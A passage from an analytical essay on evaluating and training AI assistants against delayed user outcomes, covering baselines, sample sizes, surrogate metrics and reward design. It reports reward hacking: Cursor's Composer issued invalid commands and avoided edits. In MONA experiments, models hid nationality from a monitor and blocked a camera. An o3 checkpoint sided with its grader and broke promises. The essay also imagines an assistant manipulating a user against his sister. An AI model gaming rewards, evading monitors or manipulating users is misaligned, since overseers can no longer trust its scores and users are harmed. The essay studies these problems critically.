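If a court rewarded the mediator for empty files, its developer would be tempted to build one that talks creditors into accepting very little. The researchers should therefore also record the settlement as a share of the original claim. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an AI agent in a mediation may have to put the priorities of the parties, the host institution or the paying client first. A court may mainly want fewer hearings, while the creditor wants the money. It is better to agree on the measures before the first case than to let whoever pays for the system choose them afterwards.

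The calls would take the most staff time. At 45 minutes per person, including unanswered calls, contacting both parties in 200 cases would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's work. A court could do that occasionally. The delay is a bigger problem, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the twelve-month files are complete.

### What is feasible, and for whom

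An AI company can already track how often cases are reopened and, where it has access to the codebase, how much of the assistant's code is still there later. It can also ask consenting users whether they followed the assistant's advice and whether they regret it, and pay a panel to complete well-being scales for a few months. None of this needs new technology. It mainly requires money, staff time and a willingness to risk unwelcome results.

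Other measures require the company to work with an organization that records the outcome. Schools can test pupils without the assistant, clinics have records of whether patients recovered, and courts have records of which parties returned to court. Matching these records to conversations requires identifying the users, so an independent body may have to do the matching and give the company only totals. This is slow to set up, but it makes the measures harder to game because the company doesn't control the results.

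Some delayed outcomes can't be measured yet. If a study waited 20 years to judge career advice, its results would come too late to help a developer evaluate the current product. A survey of users can't detect a falsehood that none of them ever discovers. The most troubling gap is harm to other people. If a man sends his sister a cruel message that an assistant drafted, she may know more about its effects than he does, but the company can't ask her without revealing that her brother discussed her with a chatbot.

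## How to attribute a later outcome and predict it early

Suppose 100 tenants ask an assistant how to get a deposit back from their landlord, and three months later 70 of them have the money. This doesn't show that the assistant helped, because some of them would have recovered the deposit anyway. To attribute an outcome to the assistant, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the tenants without the help or with different help. Premise 4 requires that researchers can get this estimate with a tolerable amount of money and effort.

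### Choosing a baseline

The same 70 recovered deposits can look like a success or a failure, as these invented figures show.

| What the tenants would otherwise have done | Deposits recovered that way, out of 100 | Effect of the assistant | Decision this comparison informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | +20 | Whether to offer it to people who have no other help |
| Asked the previous model | 66 | +4 | Which version to release |
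| Used a search engine | 70 | 0 | Whether to replace search with it |
| Asked a friend who works in housing | 80 | −10 | Whether to worry that people have stopped asking friends |

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin (2026) argues that researchers and journalists often forget this. In one experiment Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about equally in the two groups that had a conversation and didn't fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore reduced loneliness more than YouTube did, but no more than a stranger did. No group spent the time with friends, which might have helped more than either conversation.

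Some baselines make chatbots look better than they are. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot built to treat mental illness, compared its users with people on a waiting list, and being told to wait may itself worsen symptoms. Other baselines make chatbots look worse. A study in *Science* reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were Reddit users and advice columnists, and a user's best friend might be as affirming as the chatbots were.

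A company choosing between two versions of an AI assistant should compare them with each other, although this can't show whether either is better than ringing a friend, as people used to do. Tappin argues that the right baseline for measuring the effect on society is whatever people would otherwise have done. Researchers can investigate that with surveys, time-use diaries, records of which websites lose visitors, and experiments in which people give up chatbots for a while. But surveys rely on memory, and website records miss what happens offline. The alternatives also change as more people use AI, since friends who use chatbots themselves may be less available to talk.

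The choice of baseline may also matter in court. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could not find a definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

### What random assignment can and cannot settle

Tenants who choose to ask an assistant may be more organised than those who don't, which would distort a comparison of the two groups. Randomly assigning people to versions of the assistant solves this problem, as random assignment did in the Virginia custody study. A large enough difference in outcomes must then come from the version.

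One trial can test several changes at once. In their UK trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues varied three features of GPT-4o's instructions: how strongly the instructions stressed safety, how concrete the advice should be, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. Each feature had two settings, making eight versions. The researchers could use everyone who received advice to test each feature, so they didn't need a separate sample for each one.

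Developers should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version, because later outcomes may depend on everything the assistant told that user. They should also base uncertainty estimates on the number of users rather than the number of prompts. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot but treated each of a million prompts per version as an independent trial. The smaller of their two increases in heart reactions, 9.7%, was barely significant (p = 0.034). If each user sent ten prompts and the reactions of any one user correlated at just 0.02, the true variance would be 18% larger than their formula gives (1 + 9 × 0.02 = 1.18). The 9.7% increase would then miss the usual 0.05 threshold, though their 28% increase would still be clearly significant.

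Results are harder to interpret when people use several assistants. Suppose a new version raises the share of problems that come back from 20% to 22% among people who rely on it, but half the people in both the treatment and control groups take their problem to a rival product. The measured difference shrinks from two percentage points to one. That is still a fair estimate of the effect of releasing the version to these users, but it understates the harm to those who rely on it.

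Dropping people who used a rival assistant would make matters worse. A bad version may drive away the people it served worst, and the users who remain would look content. It is safer to ask people which assistants they use before assigning them a version, and then compare the versions within each group.

Even then, a test of one company's versions can't separate the effects of two assistants that people use together. If a tenant drafts a letter with ChatGPT and checks it with Claude, researchers could estimate each assistant's effect only by randomly giving some people one assistant, some the other, some both and some neither. They still couldn't tell which of the 70 tenants would have recovered the deposit anyway, because random assignment estimates only an average effect.

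### How many people a comparison needs

The number of people needed per group for 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For a rise from 20% to 22% in reopened problems, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 people. If the developer has to ask people what happened and only 10% reply, it must invite about 65,000 per group.

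| Change to detect | Outcomes needed per group | Invitations per group at 10% response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 65,000 |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 | 256,000 |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 118,000 | 1.2 million |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so the rival product in the last example would make the comparison larger as well as harder to interpret. The outcome in the bottom row is about as rare as the regretted actions that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run any of these comparisons, but a university or a small court could run only the first.

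### How missing answers can reverse a result

Sending more invitations doesn't correct for differences between the people who reply and those who don't. Suppose the new version is worse, and among people whose problem came back, those who used it are slightly less likely to answer, perhaps because more of them have stopped opening the app. The replies would then understate how much worse the new version is.

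| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Problems that came back | 13,000 (20%) | 14,300 (22%) |
| Replies from people whose problem came back | 1,300 (10% of them) | 1,144 (8% of them) |
| Replies from everyone else | 5,200 (10% of them) | 5,070 (10% of them) |
| Share of replies reporting that the problem came back | 20.0% | 18.4% |

The worse version now looks better, and the difference is statistically significant. The overall response rates, 10.0% and 9.6%, would hardly worry anyone. Sending ten times as many invitations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

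A simple check is to calculate how far the missing people could change the result. In the UK trial, where the losses did not differ detectably between groups, 75.6% of the advised participants who returned said they had followed the advice. The true figure would be about 72% if none of the missing 5% had followed it, and about 77% if all of them had. If only 10% of people respond, and 20% of those say their problem returned, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Paying a small random sample of the people who didn't reply to answer would narrow that range far more than another round of emails. It would be better still to use an outcome that the developer records for everyone, such as reopened support cases.

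A badly defined outcome can cause the same trouble even when no users are missing from the data. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that an outcome must be defined for every person in the experiment. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users act on the old version's advice and 100 regret it, while 800 of 1,000 act on the new version's advice and 136 regret it. Regret among those who acted falls from 20% to 17%, yet 36 more people regret acting. The developer should divide the number who regret acting by all 1,000 users, including those who didn't act.

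### Predicting the outcome before it arrives

Delay is a separate problem. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* gives the example of a streaming service that enrols users in a test over twelve weeks and wants to know who is still there 90 days after enrolling. Four months after the test starts, it knows this for only about a third of them. To avoid the wait, researchers can use a surrogate, which is an early measurement used to predict the later outcome. For the tenants, the surrogate might be whether they sent the landlord a formal letter within a week.

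In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for surrogates. Once researchers know a person's surrogate and background, knowing which treatment the person received must not improve their prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, background, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate, background)

The letter would meet this standard if the assistant influenced the deposit only by getting letters sent, but not if one version also encouraged tenants to threaten their landlords by phone.

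A single early signal rarely captures all of a treatment's effects, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction of the later outcome.

1. Find earlier data on people whose early signals and later outcome are both known.
2. Use these data to build a model that predicts the outcome from the signals and the person's background. This prediction is the surrogate index.
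3. Run the new experiment and record only the early signals.
4. Calculate the index for each participant and compare the group averages.

If the prediction is a simple weighted sum, the estimated effect is

effect = w₁ × (change in signal 1) + w₂ × (change in signal 2) + …

Suppose earlier data give a weight of 0.5 to sending the letter and 0.2 to understanding the legal deadline. A new version raises the share of users who send the letter by four percentage points and lowers the share who understand the deadline by five. The predicted effect on recovered deposits is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5, a gain of one percentage point. An assistant's index could include whether users say they intend to follow the advice or, for an AI mediator, whether the parties felt heard.

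The method depends on three assumptions.

- Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for background, the groups in the new experiment don't differ in ways that affect the results. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the signals together. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), it has two parts. The whole effect must pass through the signals, and no hidden factor may influence both the signals and the outcome.
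- Comparability means that the signals predict the outcome in the same way in the earlier data and in the new experiment.

Researchers can't test these assumptions with the data the method normally uses, because the earlier data don't show who received the treatment and the new experiment has no outcome data yet.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they already had nine years of results. The Riverside trial had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers tried to predict it from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

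| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment, taken at face value | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The early results exaggerated the long-term benefit because much of the initial gain faded. The index came close to the nine-year result after only six quarters (18 months), but a researcher who didn't have that result wouldn't have known to wait that long. After three quarters, the index wrongly predicted 4.2 points, and its standard error of only 0.4 would have made that estimate look precise.

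Because the researchers had the full data, they could test the assumptions. With six quarters of signals, surrogacy passed but comparability failed, because people in Riverside did slightly worse over the nine years than similar people elsewhere. The prediction was still good, probably because a shift that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when they are compared. Without assuming comparability, the data were consistent with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points, so the precision of the estimate came largely from that assumption.

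### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In this invented example, 1,000 people use each version of an assistant.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 500 | 700 |
| Satisfied users who benefited | 400 (80%) | 455 (65%) |
| Dissatisfied users who benefited | 200 of 500 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| All users who benefited | 600 | 545 |

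The new version satisfies more people, and satisfied users of either version are much more likely to benefit than unsatisfied ones. Yet 55 fewer people benefit from the new version than from the old one. An index built on the old version would have predicted that 700 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4 = 680 people would benefit, a gain of 80.

This could happen if the new version reassures 200 people who would have been dissatisfied with the old one. Some of them would then have asked a lawyer or a knowledgeable friend, but now they stop looking. Prentice's criterion fails because satisfied users of the two versions do not benefit equally often.

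Even if satisfaction itself causes benefit, a version of the assistant that raises satisfaction could still make later outcomes worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that a treatment can improve a surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together prevent this paradox: better surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment improves the surrogate, and the treatment does not make the outcome worse among people with the same surrogate value. Approval data can establish the second condition, but the third requires later outcomes for people who used each version.

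### Early signals in recommender systems

Teams that build recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix and Spotify, have the most experience with surrogates. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities for *Evaluating for the Long Term*. Most agreed that the early and late effects of a change usually have the same sign, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor than the early value of the outcome itself.

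Netflix has published one of the largest tests of the surrogate index. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict average results over 63 days. They report that the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were clear improvements over 63 days and none proved significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes that were clear improvements.

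The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched most of them. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes it easier to predict.

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing two months later, but new shows don't have that data yet. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, used older shows to learn how listening on each day predicts listening over 60 days. Their system makes an uncertain estimate for a new show and revises it as each day's data arrive. In a test involving hundreds of millions of users, this raised the number of days people listened per recommendation by more than 50% for new shows and by 7% overall. People tried slightly fewer shows at first, so a team watching only immediate results might have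 rejected the change. In simulations, whether someone came back on the second day was a poor substitute for the full record.

The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected are more worrying for AI assistants, because many involve the quality of content. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Flattery and false assurance are closer to clickbait than to a routine change to a recommendation algorithm, so the general rule that effects rarely change sign over time may not apply to them.

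Most of these successes also concern use rather than benefit. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to measuring satisfaction by asking viewers directly. Their answers correlated strongly with what they did afterwards, but very few viewers answered.

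### When the next model learns to raise the surrogate

A developer may validate a surrogate, such as user satisfaction, on one model and then train the next to score well on it. If the first model pleased people mostly by helping them, the next may please them in other ways, so that satisfaction no longer predicts benefit as it did. This violates the comparability assumption of the surrogate index. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which may predict sales well while advertisements are informative but stop doing so when a company switches to clickbait.

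Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they were correlated with later use. A ten-point rise in the share of replies that received a heart on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Their reward model also predicted the change in hearts across ten earlier versions, with a correlation of 0.95, but the developers had not trained any of those versions to win hearts. When they trained the chatbot to do so, it began saying goodbye too often, which the researchers suggest may win hearts at the expense of longer-term use. The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of this problem. After training had rewarded the assistant for high immediate ratings, those ratings did not detectably track benefit.

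A surrogate can also fail when the type of change is new. Participants in the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues generally agreed that an index works only for experiments similar to those it was built on, so one based on notification experiments may mislead a team that is changing rankings. Before adopting a new early measure, Netflix tried it on 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to the ones it planned to run, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

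Developers should therefore check a surrogate again whenever they train a model on it, or on something closely related, and whenever they make a new type of change. They should also check periodically, because people's use of assistants changes. The check compares later outcomes among people who gave the same early answer but used different versions. In the example of the paradox, 80% of satisfied users benefited with the old version and 65% with the new one, and about 135 satisfied users of each would be enough to detect that gap. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 of each.

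These checks can't be completed until the outcome is known. If a company releases a model every three months and the outcome takes six months to appear, the company will have released two more models by the time it learns whether the surrogate predicted the outcome for the first. It can shorten the wait by continuously following a random group of users and keeping some of them on the older version, but its prediction for the newest model will always rest on evidence from earlier ones.

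## Whether to train on delayed outcomes or only test with them

A developer with good evidence about later outcomes still has to decide how to use it. Premise 5 is that developers should judge assistants by delayed outcomes and perhaps train them on those outcomes. That covers three uses, which need different amounts of evidence and carry different risks.

Suppose a developer follows up with people six weeks after they asked its assistant for help with a family quarrel, and 12% say they regret what they did. The developer can publish that figure, or compare it with 9% for another version and release the better one. It can also turn each person's reply into a training reward, so that the kinds of answers that came before "no regrets" become more likely.

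| Use | What the figure selects among | Delay the use can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Nothing | A year or more |
| Choosing a release | A few finished versions | Weeks or a few months |
| Training reward | Very large numbers of answers | Hours or days in current systems |

Even if a developer uses delayed outcomes only to choose between releases, the winner's score tends to be inflated. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, and half of the variation in their scores comes from real differences and half from luck in which users were followed up. On average, the winner will score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical version, and half of that lead will be luck. The developer should therefore follow up a fresh group of users before publishing the winner's score. Training can distort the measure far more, because it can produce new behaviour that raises the score, while a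 release decision only picks from existing versions.

A test that relies on the training signal is also unlikely to expose a fault in that signal. For example, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both in the training reward for its GPT-4o update and in the user trial before release.

### The case for training on outcomes

Testing with delayed outcomes shows a developer which version is best, but it doesn't produce a better one. If every version was trained mainly on immediate approval, the test may only identify the least harmful one.

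Anderson and colleagues therefore want later outcomes in training as well as in evaluation. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" is reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. A reward that scores one answer at a time never penalises the repetition.

A company might prefer to change the product instead of the training, for instance by adding a setting in which the assistant challenges the user. Anderson and colleagues think this would help but not be enough, because the setting would keep conflicting with what the model had learned from user approval.

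They propose three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering sympathy without endorsing the user's account of events. The second uses another model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The third collects real outcomes and rewards whole conversations that led to less regret. But they would use follow-ups only for evaluation at first, and would train on them only after researchers had validated them.

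A model can learn things that training doesn't directly reward. A developer who finds a fault through follow-ups can correct it by training on examples of the situations that produce it, as Anthropic did with sycophancy about relationships, without using the follow-up answers as the reward.

### Systems that already learn from later results

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained three small open models to forecast real events. Each evening the system gives a model about 500 questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model has to search the web before it gives a probability. The system stores the whole attempt, looks up the answer the following evening and only then calculates the reward:

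reward = −(p − z)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. After eight daily rounds of training, the models' forecasts were generally more accurate, and their probabilities were closer to how often events happened.

This shows that training can work with a reward that arrives a day late. But forecasting has two advantages over personal advice. The model can't influence the weather in Dallas, and an honest forecast earns the highest average reward. If an event has a 60% chance, forecasting 60% earns an average of −0.24, while exaggerating to 80% earns −0.28. Even with such simple questions, the system couldn't find an answer on time for about 36% and dropped them from training, and it would have to drop many more if it were trained on career advice.

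*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the programmers who use it. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, a measure of whether the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

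Composer also learned to raise its reward without helping anyone. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

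Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can't get away with cheating as easily with real users as in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when it doesn't help. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code. But Cursor discovered through monitoring that the model was avoiding edits, which is a reason to keep some measures outside the reward. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, and Cursor is still adapting the method to longer tasks, so we can learn little from its results about rewards that take months to arrive.

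### Which answer earned the result

Credit assignment is the problem of tracing a result back to the actions that produced it. Suppose a woman consults an assistant 40 times while changing jobs, and three months later she is glad she made the change. If training rewards all 40 answers, it also reinforces an answer that misstated her notice period.

With enough users, such errors should average out, because people who received the wrong notice period would do slightly worse. But if one kind of answer changes the share of good outcomes from 50% to 51%, a developer needs about 39,000 people who received it and 39,000 who didn't to detect the difference reliably. A rater can mark the error as soon as they read the answer.

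*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated business, where an AI agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. If it lets the shelves run empty, the sales records don't show how many shoppers left with nothing.

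Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. The models recognised a delayed effect much more often than they acted on it. Across 323 runs in which customers reacted to short deliveries, the agent wrote down the connection between earlier shortages and falling orders in 21.4% of runs. It wrote down the connection and then protected all its customers within three mornings in only 3.7%.

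The researchers first trained a smaller model on a daily measure of how well it restocked individual items. The daily scores rose while profit over the 90 days fell, because orders made on different mornings shared delivery fees and cash. They then used a method that requires the ability to restart the simulation.

1. Take a saved run and restore the business to one morning between day 60 and day 85.
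2. Let the model continue from that morning four times, with the same history and the same future chance events.
3. Reward each attempt that ends the quarter with more profit than the saved run.

The four attempts are identical up to that morning, so any difference in profit must come from what the model did afterwards. This narrows the search from 90 days to between five and 30.

The trained model still lost money on a business it had never seen, but it lost an average of $1,489 less per quarter than before training. The standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could easily be zero. The model's behaviour changed more clearly. It withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and large losses became rarer. But keeping customers protected was expensive, because the model held too little stock and had to make emergency purchases on most days.

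When the advice is real, a developer can't reset the user's life to before the conversation, but could use the predictive model that Anderson and colleagues suggest and reward each answer by how much it changes the predicted outcome. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome is 50% at the start, 58% after the first answer and 47% after the second. The first answer gets a reward of 0.08 and the second gets −0.11. If the real result later replaces the last prediction, errors in the earlier predictions cancel when the developer adds up the rewards. Without that result, the assistant learns to raise the prediction, which has all the weaknesses of a surrogate.

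A long delay also means the answers used for training came from an old model. Cursor tries to train each version on data from that same version, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. If the company released a version every five hours and waited 90 days for results, the answers would come from a model 432 versions out of date.

### Rewards that depend on managing people

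The main argument against training on delayed outcomes is that a reward based on what happens to people later will reinforce anything that changes them in the direction it favors, whether or not the change helps them. This argument would apply even if the measurements were perfect.

In the follow-up survey about family quarrels, an assistant can get more replies of "no regrets" by giving good advice. It might also get them by telling a man in the first week that his sister will never understand him and then, when she stops replying, that her silence proves it. Six weeks later he has lost touch with her and regrets nothing. Training can make this pattern more common because higher scores followed it, even if the model doesn't intend the result or understand the survey.

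*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem multi-step reward hacking. A model gets a high score in a way its designer wouldn't want by combining several steps that would not have worked separately. This is harder to detect than a single bad answer, because each step can look harmless and early steps can affect how people judge later ones. Training on immediate approval can also reward manipulation, but mostly the kind that works before the conversation ends.

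Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this incentive by changing what each step is trained for. In simplified form, the two approaches maximise:

Ordinary training: reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

MONA: reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be later

Ordinary training uses γ to set how much later rewards count, while MONA ignores later rewards entirely. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer (a person or another AI system) can recognise as useful. If the model wrote "your sister will never understand you", it would be rewarded only if the overseer could see why that was good advice. A good result in the later survey could not make up for a bad explanation.

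The researchers compared the two approaches in three artificial tasks, giving both the same rewards for each step.

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote easy tests that poor code could pass | Did better on hidden tests, despite a lower training score |
| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide using only the edited text | Hinted at nationality through the tone of the edited text | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
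| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the researchers set up the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still signalled nationality to itself by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

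In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues made approval for the first step depend on what happened next, as hindsight ratings do. They passed the edited application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and scored its decision. The hidden signals came back. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They contrast this with the hindsight simulation of Liang and colleagues, and expect foresight to be safer for future systems that are much more capable than people.

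That leaves a disagreement about when to judge advice. Liang and colleagues showed that judging it before its consequences are known can reward false assurances, while Farquhar and colleagues showed that judging it afterwards can reward hidden strategies. MONA does not protect against false assurances, because a flattering answer is a single step and MONA will reinforce it if the overseer likes it.

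A system trained with MONA should also almost always achieve less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder until the game was over. A good but unusual approach to a family quarrel might be equally hard to recognise in advance. The researchers consider MONA "probably unnecessary" for current systems and recommend closer monitoring first.

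The experiments are also far from ordinary advice. Two had only two steps, the third took place on a small grid, and none involved a person whom the model could influence over several weeks. They show that longer-term rewards can teach a model to defeat a check on its behaviour. It is reasonable to infer that the same process would teach an assistant to manage its users, but the experiments didn't test this.

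### Models that learn to please the grader

If a model learns to aim at whatever its grader rewards, a better measure of benefit may improve its behaviour only where it expects to be measured. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The tendency is hard to see in normal use because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

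The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
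|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. The versions came from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

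These results count against relying too heavily on any training reward, including immediate approval, and don't show that delayed outcomes are worse. But they weaken the hope that a model rewarded for people's long-term benefit would come to aim at that benefit, since it might instead learn to aim for good survey results. Højmark and colleagues also warn that such a model could do well in safety tests and behave differently when it believes nobody is checking, so a developer needs some evidence that the model can't recognise as a test.

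### Designs between testing and training

Training directly on delayed outcomes makes the most sense for tasks such as forecasting and programming, where the outcomes arrive soon and depend little on anyone's state of mind. For personal advice, the reward would be slow, hard to assign and open to manipulation, but developers can still learn from the outcomes indirectly.

The most cautious design uses delayed outcomes only to audit the model, not to train it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. A developer could get consent from many users in advance and choose whom to contact only after their conversations have ended, so that nothing in a conversation would show that the result was going to be checked. But using the audit to choose every release would gradually select for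 models that pass it. One measure, perhaps interviews by outside researchers, should therefore be used only for reporting.

A second design uses outcomes to train the raters. They could read old conversations, predict what happened to the users and then see the results. A developer could score their predictions with the rule from FutureWorld, give more weight to the best forecasters and have them judge new answers. The assistant would then learn from raters whose foresight had improved with experience, and no reward would depend directly on what its own users later did or said.

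This would not remove the danger completely. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market in the loan task. Traders might notice the hint about nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the trick. Similarly, a rater who learned only to predict survey answers could favour advice that turns people against their relatives, if that advice reliably produced contented replies. Raters should therefore explain why an answer would help, and they should learn from other outcomes as well as the user's own opinion.

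Developers could also use outcomes to choose among early signals. Suppose they score answers for ten features and find that users have fewer regrets when the assistant asks about the other person's point of view. They could then reward that feature without waiting six weeks for each user. But after training, they would have to check again whether the question is still linked to fewer regrets, because a model might learn to add it to every reply, including replies to people whose relatives are violent.

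Another approach leaves the model unchanged and stores lessons outside it. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule about what to do in a particular situation, which it could look up later. Over four attempts at each of 97 tasks, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without a memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high.

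This method suits delayed outcomes because one model can use rules learned by another. Both models in the study did better when they used rules written by the other, so a result that arrives after six months could still help whichever model is in use by then. The rules are also in ordinary language, so a reviewer could find and delete a rule to discourage complaints, although no person reviewed the rules in this experiment. But the experiment had simulated customers, repeated tasks and verdicts that were always right, and advice about a family quarrel has none of these advantages.

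### What the companies say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects those whom ChatGPT really helps to keep subscribing. After the GPT-4o episode, the company said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but the statement doesn't define that measure or report any results from it.

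Anthropic's aims are more detailed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give appropriate weight to users' long-term flourishing and to avoid encouraging excessive reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants code but doesn't want to learn programming. The document sets goals for behaviour but doesn't include a way to find out whether users flourished. One of its goals, that people should leave conversations "feeling better off", is close to user satisfaction at the end of a conversation.

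Both companies' aims cover more of users' lives than the evidence described earlier does. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only within the same conversation, and OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

Commercial incentives may help explain the gap. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets reward continued interaction, even when people would be better off with less. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence over the industry. Even a company with good intentions therefore has a reason to hesitate before releasing a model that is better for people but less popular.

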